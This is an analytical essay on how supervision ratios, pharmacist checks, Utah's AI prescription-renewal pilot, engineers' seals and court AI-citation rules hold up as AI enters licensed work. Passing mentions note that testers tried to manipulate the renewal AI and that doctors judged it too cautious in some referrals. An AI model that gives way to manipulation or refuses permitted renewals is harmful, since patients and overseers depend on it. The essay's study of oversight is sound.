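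It is far from certain that the ratios caused the harm, because nobody assigned them at random. Hospitals may give each anaesthesiologist more rooms on busy days, when surgeons and ward nurses are stretched too, and their workload could cause some of the harm. But a scheduler who gives one anaesthesiologist four rooms probably picks easier cases, and if the records don't fully capture how easy they were, the true effect is larger than the measured one. The average also doesn't show the simultaneous starts that Epstein and Dexter found. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the result needs replication, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*.

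Still, harm in this study rises within the range Medicare allows, so four rooms per anaesthesiologist has not been proven safe. But a hospital that went from four rooms each to two would need twice as many anaesthesiologists.

### States that removed the physician

A 2018 study by the economists Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova used the different dates on which states let NPs practise without supervision to estimate the effects on patients. After a state made this change, people had more routine check-ups, and patients with conditions that good primary care can control made fewer emergency visits. This is the reverse of what might be expected if closer supervision protects patients. Part of the gain came from easier access to care, so the study does not show that an NP treats a given patient as well as a physician would.

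Results from emergency departments are less favourable. Yiqun Chen and David Chan studied those run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which allows NPs to practise independently. Patients treated by NPs stayed 11% longer than those treated by physicians and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions. Chen told The Hospitalist that NPs could treat simpler cases or work where no doctor was available, but that using them as independent providers for relatively complicated cases did not seem a good idea.

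Both professions also promote the evidence that suits them. The National League for Nursing's *Bloomberg Businessweek Gets It Wrong* (2024) cites similar quality of care in chronic disease. The AMA cites a Mississippi clinic where NPs and PAs with their own lists of patients had higher costs, more referrals and more emergency visits than physicians. But those clinicians had access to a collaborating physician, so the example shows that collaboration did not close the gap. It does not show that ending collaboration would widen it.

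These findings are compatible with Burns and colleagues' result, because an anaesthesiologist's absence matters within minutes, while an NP managing blood pressure usually has time to ask somebody. The effect of abolishing supervision also depends on what the supervision involved. If it was a monthly text message, dropping the requirement removes almost no checking, so finding no harm afterwards is weak evidence about what close supervision would achieve.

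### What a ratio counts

Most of these limits count people, as do the limits many states set on pharmacy technicians. That is a reasonable stand-in for workload only while each person's output stays about the same. The number of visits a physician answers for is

visits per day = clinicians supervised × visits per clinician

Eight PAs who each see 20 patients a day produce 160 visits. If AI writes their notes and handles their messages, and each sees 30 patients instead, the supervising physician is responsible for 240 visits. To keep the total from exceeding 160, California would have to cut its limit from eight PAs to five. Similarly, when the software company doubled its pull requests per developer, a ratio of developers to reviewers would not have changed.

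Under Missouri's rule on charts, a physician's review work grows with the number of charts the NPs produce. Six NPs who see 20 patients a day produce 120 charts, of which the physician reviews 12 a day on average. At five minutes each, that takes an hour. If each NP sees 30 patients, the physician reviews 18 charts, which takes an hour and a half. The extra work might lead the physician to supervise fewer NPs or to skim the charts. AI-written charts may also be harder to check, since a fluent note can look complete even if the examination was not, and the reviewer was not in the room.

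Medicare's anaesthesia rule holds up better because it limits the number of operations in progress under one anaesthesiologist. Software that completes the anaesthetic record faster does not shorten the surgery or let an anaesthesiologist attend two patients at once. Better monitoring could give hospitals a reason to ask for a fifth room, but regulators could study how that would affect patient outcomes, as Burns and colleagues did for up to four rooms.

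A limit on how many people a physician supervises also does not cover work that software does by itself. California's limit of eight applies to licensed PAs, so an AI system that sorted patients' messages or drafted prescriptions for a physician's approval would not count toward it, however many patients it dealt with.

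## Can a mandatory check on medicines be relaxed safely?

Before a US pharmacy dispenses a prescription medicine, a pharmacist normally checks that the prescription suits the patient, given the dose, any allergies and the patient's other medicines. The pharmacist also checks that the package holds the prescribed drug, strength and quantity. Some states let a trained technician do the package check. Utah is testing a bigger change, an AI system that decides whether a patient's existing prescription should continue.

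*Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, a small focus-group study with pharmacists, describes the product check, in which the pharmacist opens the bottle, rereads the label, matches the product's code number and compares the pills with a reference picture. Interruptions, heavy workloads and pills of similar size all make this harder. But the check has a right answer, so a technician can learn it and someone else can verify the result afterwards. The case for delegation covers only this check, because judging whether a drug suits a patient takes clinical training and two pharmacists may reasonably disagree.

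### Technicians who check technicians

In tech-check-tech, also called technician product verification, one technician fills an order and a second, specially trained technician verifies it. A pharmacist has usually already approved the order for that patient. California's hospital rule allows tech-check-tech only for ward stock and single-dose packages for inpatients. A hospital that uses the practice must also send pharmacists to the wards to provide clinical services, so the rule is not simply a way to employ fewer pharmacists.

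Wisconsin's pharmacy rules set a numerical standard for technicians who check medicines. A technician needs accredited training or 500 hours of experience, and must also complete a trial of at least 500 checks over at least five days. A licensed person re-examines every check in the trial, and the technician must get 99.8% right, which allows one mistake in 500. After that, a licensed person audits at least 5% of the technician's checks, and a technician whose accuracy falls below the standard has to qualify again.

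Adams, Martin and Stolpe (2011), in *"Tech-check-tech"*, counted at least nine states that allowed some form of the practice, mostly in hospitals. Wisconsin and other states have since extended it to community pharmacies. The 2011 review covered 11 studies published since 1978, in which technicians' checks were on average 99.6% accurate and pharmacists' were 99.3%. Six of the studies found a statistically significant difference in the technicians' favour, but the reviewers warned that the research had important limitations.

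Accuracy rates can overstate how well a checker performs, because most doses are right before anyone checks them. If technicians fill 1,000 doses and get 5 wrong, a checker who approves every dose without looking is 99.5% accurate. The share of errors caught is a better measure, but few studies report it. In two that did, technicians caught 97% of errors and pharmacists caught 94%.

A rare disaster may also not show up in an average. In *Expanded Technician Roles versus Patient Safety*, Ensom and Tierney (2004) discussed medication errors "with catastrophic results" in a hospital pharmacy that used tech-check-tech, and asked whether the profession had expanded the technician's role too far.

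### Iowa's community pharmacies

Hospital results may not carry over to community pharmacies, where no nurse looks at the medicine before the patient takes it. Iowa therefore tried letting technicians check refills in seven community pharmacies over 18 months. *The Iowa New Practice Model* (Andreski, Myers and colleagues, 2018) compared these refills with those that pharmacists had checked during a baseline period.

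| | Pharmacists verify | Technicians verify |
|---|---|---|
| Refills with an undetected error | 0.27% | 0.51% |
| Refills with an undetected error affecting patient safety | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Pharmacists' time spent on dispensing | 67% | 49% |
| Pharmacists' time spent on patient care | 20% | 35% |

Neither increase in errors was statistically significant, but the overall error rate nearly doubled, and a pilot of this size could easily miss a real increase when errors are so rare. The results do rule out a collapse in accuracy. NACDS, the trade association for chain pharmacies, says the pilot suggests "uncompromised patient safety" because both groups were more than 99% accurate. But with errors this rare, both groups could exceed 99% even if one made twice as many mistakes.

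The change in how pharmacists spent their time is much clearer. They provided 5.2 services per hour, such as advice and medication reviews, up from 2.9. Services that an insurer or patient paid for did not increase significantly, so the pharmacies provided most of the extra care for free. An employer who earns nothing from the freed hours has a reason to use them for more dispensing or to schedule fewer pharmacists.

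### How pace affects the pharmacist's other check

How employers use that time matters because a busy pharmacist may neglect the clinical check. Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist Workload and Pharmacy Characteristics*, found that the risk of dispensing a pair of drugs that could interact dangerously rose by about 3% for each additional prescription per pharmacist hour. If that held across the range, going from 14 prescriptions an hour to 24 would raise the risk by about a third (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The study compared pharmacies without changing anyone's workload, and busy pharmacies may differ in other ways, such as having sicker customers who take more drugs.

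Delegating the product check could therefore make the clinical check safer, as long as the pharmacy doesn't fill the spare time with more prescriptions.

Many states also limit how many technicians one pharmacist may supervise. California State Board of Pharmacy (2022) tabulated these limits, along with each state's training requirements and the tasks technicians may do. At that time, California generally allowed a community pharmacy one technician for its first pharmacist and two for each additional pharmacist, while some states set no numerical limit.

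These ratios indirectly affect pace. If four technicians each fill 15 prescriptions an hour and the pharmacist must verify them all, the pharmacist has one minute for each. A cap of two technicians would allow two minutes. Once technicians verify one another's work, the cap no longer protects the pharmacist's time for the product check, but it still limits how many prescriptions reach the pharmacist for clinical review.

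### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's trial relaxes a different requirement, the prescriber's approval. When a patient with a chronic condition runs out of refills, a doctor or another licensed prescriber normally has to authorise more. A 2024 state law lets regulators temporarily suspend such rules for a company. In October 2025 they signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Doctronic charged $4 a renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

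The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits Doctronic's system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The about 190 medicines it may renew include blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

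A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the drug requires. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a doctor.

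The agreement withdraws the doctor in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Regulators later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the state must still approve the move. Under the original rule, 250 routine renewals of blood pressure tablets could have counted towards ending advance review of blood thinners. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes, so if the groups match those classes, doctors will have to review more than 2,000 renewals in advance. Regulators also removed two drugs from the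 list, the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide and the headache ingredient butalbital.

### How often doctors agreed with the AI

Seven months into the partnership, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months of results, which came from a small sample, the AI recommended renewing 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor to review them agreed on about 66 and asked for more information on the other 6 or so. A second doctor accepted most of those, leaving about 2 that neither doctor considered appropriate to renew on the information the AI had collected. The AI passed the remaining 28 requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about 9.

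The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement between reviewers is a reasonable benchmark for a judgement on which doctors differ. But the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic and were judging recommendations its AI had already made, which tends to pull reviewers towards agreement. The 97% figure behind the last 2 disagreements is also generous, since it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

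None of this shows whether patients did as well as they would have with an ordinary renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, states that regulators had heard of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. A doctor had approved every renewal, so the safety record reflects the doctors' work as well as the AI's.

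The results also limit how much time the system can save. Even in the last phase, doctors would see the 28 requests that the AI referred to them and up to 7 of the 72 it approved, or about a third of all requests. To save more time, the AI would have to refer fewer cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, but the doctors would not have reviewed that version of the system.

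### Objections from doctors

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

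The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. That answers the worry about the first phase, but the board mainly objected to what the program was designed to become. The American College of Physicians made this objection explicit in its letter, opposing any AI approval without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request can be when somebody notices that a patient is getting worse.

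The strength of the objection depends partly on how carefully doctors renew prescriptions now. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks eight kinds of question could be an improvement. But a doctor who renews in seconds may know the patient or have the medical record open. In May, regulators examined whether to require the AI to have access to patients' existing records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and their later presentation to the board listed better record access among the changes to the pilot.

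Other objections concern oversight. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor, and that Doctronic would not say whether it had sought permission from the FDA. The state has since set up a working group with the licensing board.

### Two standards of evidence

Utah required less evidence before starting than the technicians' programs had, even though the task was harder. Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, not prescription renewals, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in the journal JAMA Health Forum praised the state's safeguards but criticised the limited evidence before launch and the unresolved question of accountability.

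Utah's second agreement, with the mental health company Legion Health, is stricter on paper:

| | Wisconsin technicians | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this the right product? | Should this prescription continue? | Should this psychiatric prescription continue? |
| Full review at the start | 500 checks per technician | 250 prescriptions per medicine group | 250 requests |
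| Pass mark | 99.8% accuracy | No figure in the signed agreement | More than 98% agreement with doctors |
| Next stage | Audits begin | 1,000 patients, reviewed afterwards | 1,000 requests, reviewed afterwards, with more than 99% agreement |
| Continuing audit | At least 5% | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample |

Legion's test allows only four disagreements in 250, so Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first reviewer would fail it, as would the 97% after a second opinion. That limit may be too strict for decisions on which competent doctors disagree, and it could encourage reviewers to go along with the AI. Wisconsin can require 99.8% because an auditor can open the package and see who was right.

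The state expanded the scheme in October 2026 by announcing pilots for acne treatment, pelvic floor physical therapy and another renewal service (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In the acne pilot, two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first. Before lighter review can begin, the AI and the doctors must agree at least 95% of the time, and the AI must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it.

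### Whose name is on the prescription

Every AI renewal goes out under a licensed doctor's name. Regulators say that the doctor approves each one, either directly or through the protocol set for the AI, and that patients keep their right to sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure.

In the Doctronic agreement, however, the state promised not to enforce several conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. That removes much of the threat of discipline that normally makes a signer accountable. The change makes little difference while doctors review each renewal before it goes out, but in the later phases the pharmacist who fills the prescription would be the first person to look at it.

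## What does an engineer's seal certify about work done by others?

An engineer's seal is a stamp, in ink or digital form, that only a state-licensed engineer may use. It certifies to clients and building officials that the engineer controlled the work as it developed. Under most US rules, an engineer who first sees a design when it is finished may not seal it, however carefully they review it. This makes it hard to use AI in engineering the way people often propose, with software doing the work and a professional checking the result.

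### The conditions for responsible charge

States write their own rules, but the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of state licensing boards, publishes model texts for them. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), in the version dated August 2022, engineers must seal, sign and date final drawings, calculations and reports that go to a client or public agency. The seal certifies that the engineer did the work or had it under responsible charge. NCEES's model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision", according to the NSPE, the National Society of Professional Engineers. The engineer must meet and document four conditions:

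- the client asked the engineer, or the engineer's firm, for the work directly;
- the engineer supervised the preparation and contributed to it before it was complete;
- the engineer reviewed the final documents;
- the engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

An engineer who only receives a finished drawing cannot meet the supervision condition. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) likewise holds that reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, is not responsible charge.

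A drawing shows the designer's choices but may leave out the assumptions behind them. Suppose it shows a beam strong enough for an office floor, but the client plans to fill the room with paper archives, which are much heavier. A reviewer who never spoke to the client could check the beam, find it correct and approve a dangerous floor.

States differ on which decisions the engineer must make personally. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on "technical matters of policy and design". Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions* also allow the engineer to review and approve decisions proposed by others before they are carried out, as long as the engineer considers alternatives. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists actions that count as evidence of responsible charge, such as setting the method and quality controls, communicating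 with clients and correcting errors.

Until May 2024, North Carolina let engineers take responsible charge only of their own employees' work (Tripp, 2024, *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*). Engineers may now supervise subcontractors too, but they must direct the work throughout and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*.

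### Plan stamping

Plan stamping means sealing a design without having supervised it. The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which issues opinions on engineers' conduct, has considered such cases since 1964. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping* describes the first, in which a state health department put its district engineer's seal on all plans, including those an assistant had worked on.

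In a later case, a public agency hired an engineer to draft the agency's own design for utility repairs. The engineer never received the details needed to design the repairs or verify the agency's methods. The NSPE's ethics board concluded that the engineer was not in responsible charge, and that agencies should not expect a seal in such cases because providing one devalues engineers' work or amounts to plan stamping. The engineer could not properly seal the drawings despite having prepared them, so a proper seal depends on who makes the engineering decisions. An engineer who makes those decisions could reasonably leave the drafting to software.

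Courts do not always punish engineers who seal plans that somebody else began. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects* concerned an engineer who changed an architect's plans so that the city would approve them, then signed and sealed them. A state commission had authorised the licensing board to discipline him, but the court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that he had met his duty to take full responsibility for the plans by reviewing, changing and sealing them. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) makes engineers personally responsible for the contents of documents they seal. Missouri therefore seems to place more weight than the NCEES rules do on accepting responsibility, and less on having supervised the work from the start.

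Forgery is a separate problem. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describes a rise in complaints that contractors on freelance websites such as Upwork and Fiverr use engineers' names and seals without permission. Often the engineer finds out only when a client or official calls with a question. One NCEES committee decided to leave the seal rule unchanged until the boards have settled on security measures beyond the seal. The chair of another committee raised the possibility of digital authentication like that used in banking. Such authentication would make forgery harder, but it would not stop a plan stamper, who uses a genuine seal.

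### The Hyatt Regency walkways

In July 1981 two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, collapsed and killed 114 people. Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked for Gillum's firm, had managed the project.

One walkway hung directly above the other. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods, so the connections at the upper walkway carried only that walkway's load. The steel fabricator proposed using separate rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. If the two walkways carried equal loads, this change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections.

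According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, Duncan approved the change and recommended it to the architect without confirming that it was acceptable. He also approved the fabricator's detailed drawings without the review that the firm's policy required. According to *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, the state found him guilty of gross negligence, and of misconduct for assuring the architects that the connection was safe without doing the calculations.

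The state held Gillum liable for Duncan's acts and omissions because Gillum had assumed that liability by sealing the drawings. It also held that Gillum himself was grossly negligent because he had not made sure the designs were sound before he sealed them. Both men lost their Missouri licences, and an appeals court upheld the discipline.

The American Society of Civil Engineers judged Gillum less harshly than the court did. He had argued that each person in the design process was responsible for their own part. The society's conduct committee rejected this argument and recommended expelling him (ASCE, 2007). The governing board found him "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct, and suspended his membership for three years. The court and the society disagreed about how far Gillum was personally at fault for relying on a colleague, but both held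 him responsible for the colleague's mistakes.

### Taking over someone else's design

Engineers retire, move between firms and reuse good designs, so the rules allow an engineer to seal work that another engineer started. How much the new engineer must recheck depends on what the new seal covers.

| Situation | What the sealing engineer must do | What the seal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a sealed document | Describe and date the changes, and have responsible charge of them | The revisions |
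| Replacing an engineer who is unavailable | Redo all the professional work, including calculations and code research | The whole design |
| Adapting a standard design to a site (NCEES) | The same as for replacing an engineer | The whole design |
| Adapting a standard design to a site (North Carolina) | Review code compliance, design adequacy and suitability for the site | Site adaptation and code compliance |
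| Coordinating a project with several engineers | Make sure that the engineer responsible for each technical part has sealed it | Coordination |

The NCEES entries come from its Model Rules, and North Carolina's lighter requirement for standard designs comes from ACEC's summary, *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance*. Utah has an arrangement similar to the one in the last row. According to Counsel Stack, an engineer there can seal plans that another licensed professional partly prepared, after identifying their own portion and reviewing it thoroughly.

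Under the NCEES rules, a successor engineer doesn't have to redo the drafting. If a design took 100 hours, 40 of them drafting, the successor would still have 60 hours of work, so the job would go at most 1.7 times as fast. If a board treated an AI-generated design like one inherited from another engineer, AI could save about the same amount of time.

With a standard design, one engineer works through and seals the original, and others only adapt it to each site. An AI tool, however, may produce a new design for every request, with no sealed original behind it. The engineer would then have to check the design itself as well as its fit with the site.

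### An ethics ruling on AI-drafted plans

The NSPE ethics board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer used AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans for changing groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The supervisor who used to review the engineer's reports had retired, and the engineer had never used the software.

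The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board ruled that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge over the tool and its output. It accepted the engineer's check of the report, which it compared to reviewing an intern's draft, but found the report partly unethical because the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations.

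In this opinion, the board cited the rule that reviewing a document after it has been prepared is not enough, yet it accepted a report that AI had drafted and the engineer had then checked. This is probably because the engineer was involved before a draft existed, having observed the site for more than a year, supplied the information and refined the prompts. Facts in a report are also easier to compare with published sources than choices in a design.

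For design work, the board advised engineers to set guidelines and constraints for the AI first, then challenge its recommendations and make sure they understand the output before accepting it. The board compared this to directing an intern.

The opinion is also ambiguous about disclosing AI use to clients. In its discussion, the board treated the AI's contribution as significant enough to warrant disclosure, but it concluded that engineers have no general duty to disclose AI use unless their contract requires it. It encouraged them to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

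The board took the mistakes in the plans as a sign of insufficient review. If the AI had made no mistakes, the same cursory review would still have fallen short of responsible charge, but the client would have had no reason to complain.

### What licensing boards have added

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025, which the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors reproduced in full in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter to the state's licence holders. The statement says that engineers remain responsible for decisions, must not use AI to work outside their competence, and must perform independent checks before relying on AI output. They should also be able to document the methods, data and assumptions behind the results. The statement does not specify how much checking is enough, and it encourages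 state boards to write their own rules. Idaho's board told engineers that the state had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is firmer about records in the AI guidelines it approved in July 2025. Engineers must accept full responsibility for the work, however much of it AI did, and must keep calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs to demonstrate responsible charge.

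The principle that engineers answer for what their software produces is much older than these documents, and has been a rule in Florida since 1993 (Florida Administrative Code, *Use of Computer Software and Hardware*). It is less clear whether an engineer can exercise the control that the seal certifies. In *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), Raybon, who directs Florida's licensing board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm has produced.

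In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggested that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She recommended that firms learn to use AI on administrative work before applying it to anything that needs a seal.

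### Can prompting and checking count as control?

Two engineers might each use an AI tool to design a warehouse roof. One enters the dimensions and location, gets complete drawings, corrects two errors and seals the drawings. The other first chooses the structural system, loads and safety margins, then asks the tool for proposals, rejects some, and recalculates the critical members and connections separately.

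Both engineers reviewed the final drawings and could change them. But the first had little input before the design was complete, which is closer to plan stamping. The second can make a good case that they met all four NCEES conditions.

The argument for the second approach is that responsible charge has never required engineers to do everything themselves. In a 1990 opinion that it later cited in the AI case, the NSPE board found it ethical to seal documents made with computer-aided design systems, including those prepared by other engineers under the signer's direction and control. AI might also help engineers consider alternatives, which Florida's rule requires. Only final documents need a seal, so an engineer could use a tool to generate twenty layouts without having to seal each one.

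A design tool may choose bolt sizes, connection details and load paths that the engineer never specified. Alabama's wording requires the engineer to have made the technical decisions, so approving the tool's choices might not be enough. North Carolina's requirement to answer questions about the decisions is also hard to meet if the engineer knows that a detail passes a calculation but not why the tool chose it. The Hyatt Regency collapse began with one connection that nobody had checked, and an AI tool can make hundreds of choices in a single design.

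The second engineer's approach should therefore qualify under Florida's wording, but in Alabama it would depend on how many of the design choices the engineer had made personally. The approach is also slow. If the roof has 30 types of connection and each takes 20 minutes to recalculate, the recalculation alone takes 10 hours. An engineer working 40 hours a week could do this for at most four roofs a week, even if the tool designed each roof in a minute.

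The engineer must also be able to prove that this work took place. NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), training slides from North Carolina's transport department, states that engineers bear the burden of demonstrating responsible charge. An engineer would have difficulty demonstrating it with records that show only one prompt and a seal applied an hour later.

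## Do court rules on AI make lawyers check their filings?

An American lawyer may sign a court filing that somebody else drafted entirely, as long as the lawyer checks it first. Licensing rules usually forbid engineers to seal drawings on those terms. Since 2023, judges worried about AI have added their own requirements to the lawyer's duty to check. Courts have kept finding more filings that cite invented cases, and nobody has measured whether there would be even more without the new rules.

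### What the signature already certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers civil cases in US federal trial courts, requires a lawyer to sign every motion and similar paper. People who represent themselves must sign their own. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to, and that they are not filing it for an improper purpose such as harassment.

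Rule 11 does not mention citations, but an argument that relies on an invented case is not supported by existing law. *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 decision in which a federal judge in Brooklyn held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on. The lawyer in that case had asked an AI tool for cases and filed them without checking. The judge found a violation but imposed no penalty, because Rule 11 leaves sanctions to the court's discretion and limits them to what is needed to deter a repeat.

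In its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, said that law firm managers must set clear policies on generative AI and that supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure the people under them meet their professional duties when using it. The opinion is advice that courts and state regulators can follow or ignore. As Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, points out, the opinion does not set a fixed amount of checking, and the level required depends on the tool and the task.

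Courts have had to decide how responsible signers are for work done by others. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its invented citations. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken conduct rules, but sanctioned only the other two. A New York lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. According to The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, the court treated this as abandoning duties that a lawyer cannot delegate.

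### From *Mata v. Avianca* to the Fifth Circuit

*Mata v. Avianca* was an injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly by misleading him when he asked about the cases. He attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, at first loaded the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases.

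Judges had started to react before that ruling. On 30 May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order, which sets a judge's rules for every case in their own courtroom. Lawyers had to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings, or that a human would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional database. By 5 June, *Federal Judges Revise Court Rules to Require Certification* (Christoff and Riley, 2023) reported that several judges had imposed such requirements. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reported 23 orders in February 2024, covering about 2% of more than 1,600 federal trial judges.

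The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered extending Judge Starr's approach to everyone who filed there. It dropped the idea in June 2024 after mixed reactions from lawyers. Its notice reminded them of their existing duties and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". The notice also cited the wrong rule, one about bankruptcy appeals instead of lawyer discipline. A law firm and another judge repeated the mistake, according to The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations*. The court didn't correct it until 2026.

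### What the orders demand

The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a public tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. In July 2026 it had 756 entries on AI in drafting or filings, and only 5 that prohibited AI. The tracker also includes decisions in which courts punished somebody, so not all of the 756 are orders. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) puts the number of judges' orders at more than 100.

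| Demand | Example | What the filer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Judge Stephen Vaden, US Court of International Trade | Name the AI tool and identify the text it helped draft |
| Certification of a check | Florida state courts | Represent, by signing, that the authorities cited are real and accurate |
| Ban | Western District of North Carolina | Certify with each brief that AI did not help prepare it |
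| Nothing new | Eastern District of Virginia | Follow the existing rules |

Many orders combine the first two. Law360 found in 2024 that most orders let people use AI if they disclosed it and certified that the content was accurate. Judge Leslie Kobayashi of Hawaii, for example, wrote that anyone using generative AI "must disclose in the document that AI was used". Judge Vaden also requires a certificate, but in his the lawyer certifies that using the tool did not reveal protected information to outsiders, according to Ballard Spahr (2024).

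Of these demands, only requiring lawyers to certify that they checked a filing makes anyone look up a case. Disclosure may help the judge and the other side see which filings to distrust, but it can also leave the checking to them. A ban is hard to follow now that legal research databases have AI built in. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026, the lawyer had used a Westlaw AI product. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time.

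Some courts have since adopted a single rule instead of leaving the matter to individual judges. Florida's rule took effect in July 2026 and replaced individual judges' certification orders across the state. Its requirement that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" applies whether or not the filer used AI, so the rule doesn't need to define AI. The National Law Review's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* reports that Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge, has asked the federal judiciary to add the same words to Rule 11. Connecticut's state courts have also adopted a verification rule, and Texas and Pennsylvania have proposed their own.

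The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, proposed the most detailed version in September 2026. It would require a human to verify independently that every authority exists, every quotation is accurate and the legal analysis is sound. Filing the document would count as certification, with no separate form.

Other courts have decided against requiring disclosure. Illinois has a policy that nobody should have to disclose AI use in a pleading, according to LMICK's *State and Federal Court Orders Regarding AI Usage*. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge there, withdrew his own order after almost a year, calling it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

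### How many filings cite invented cases

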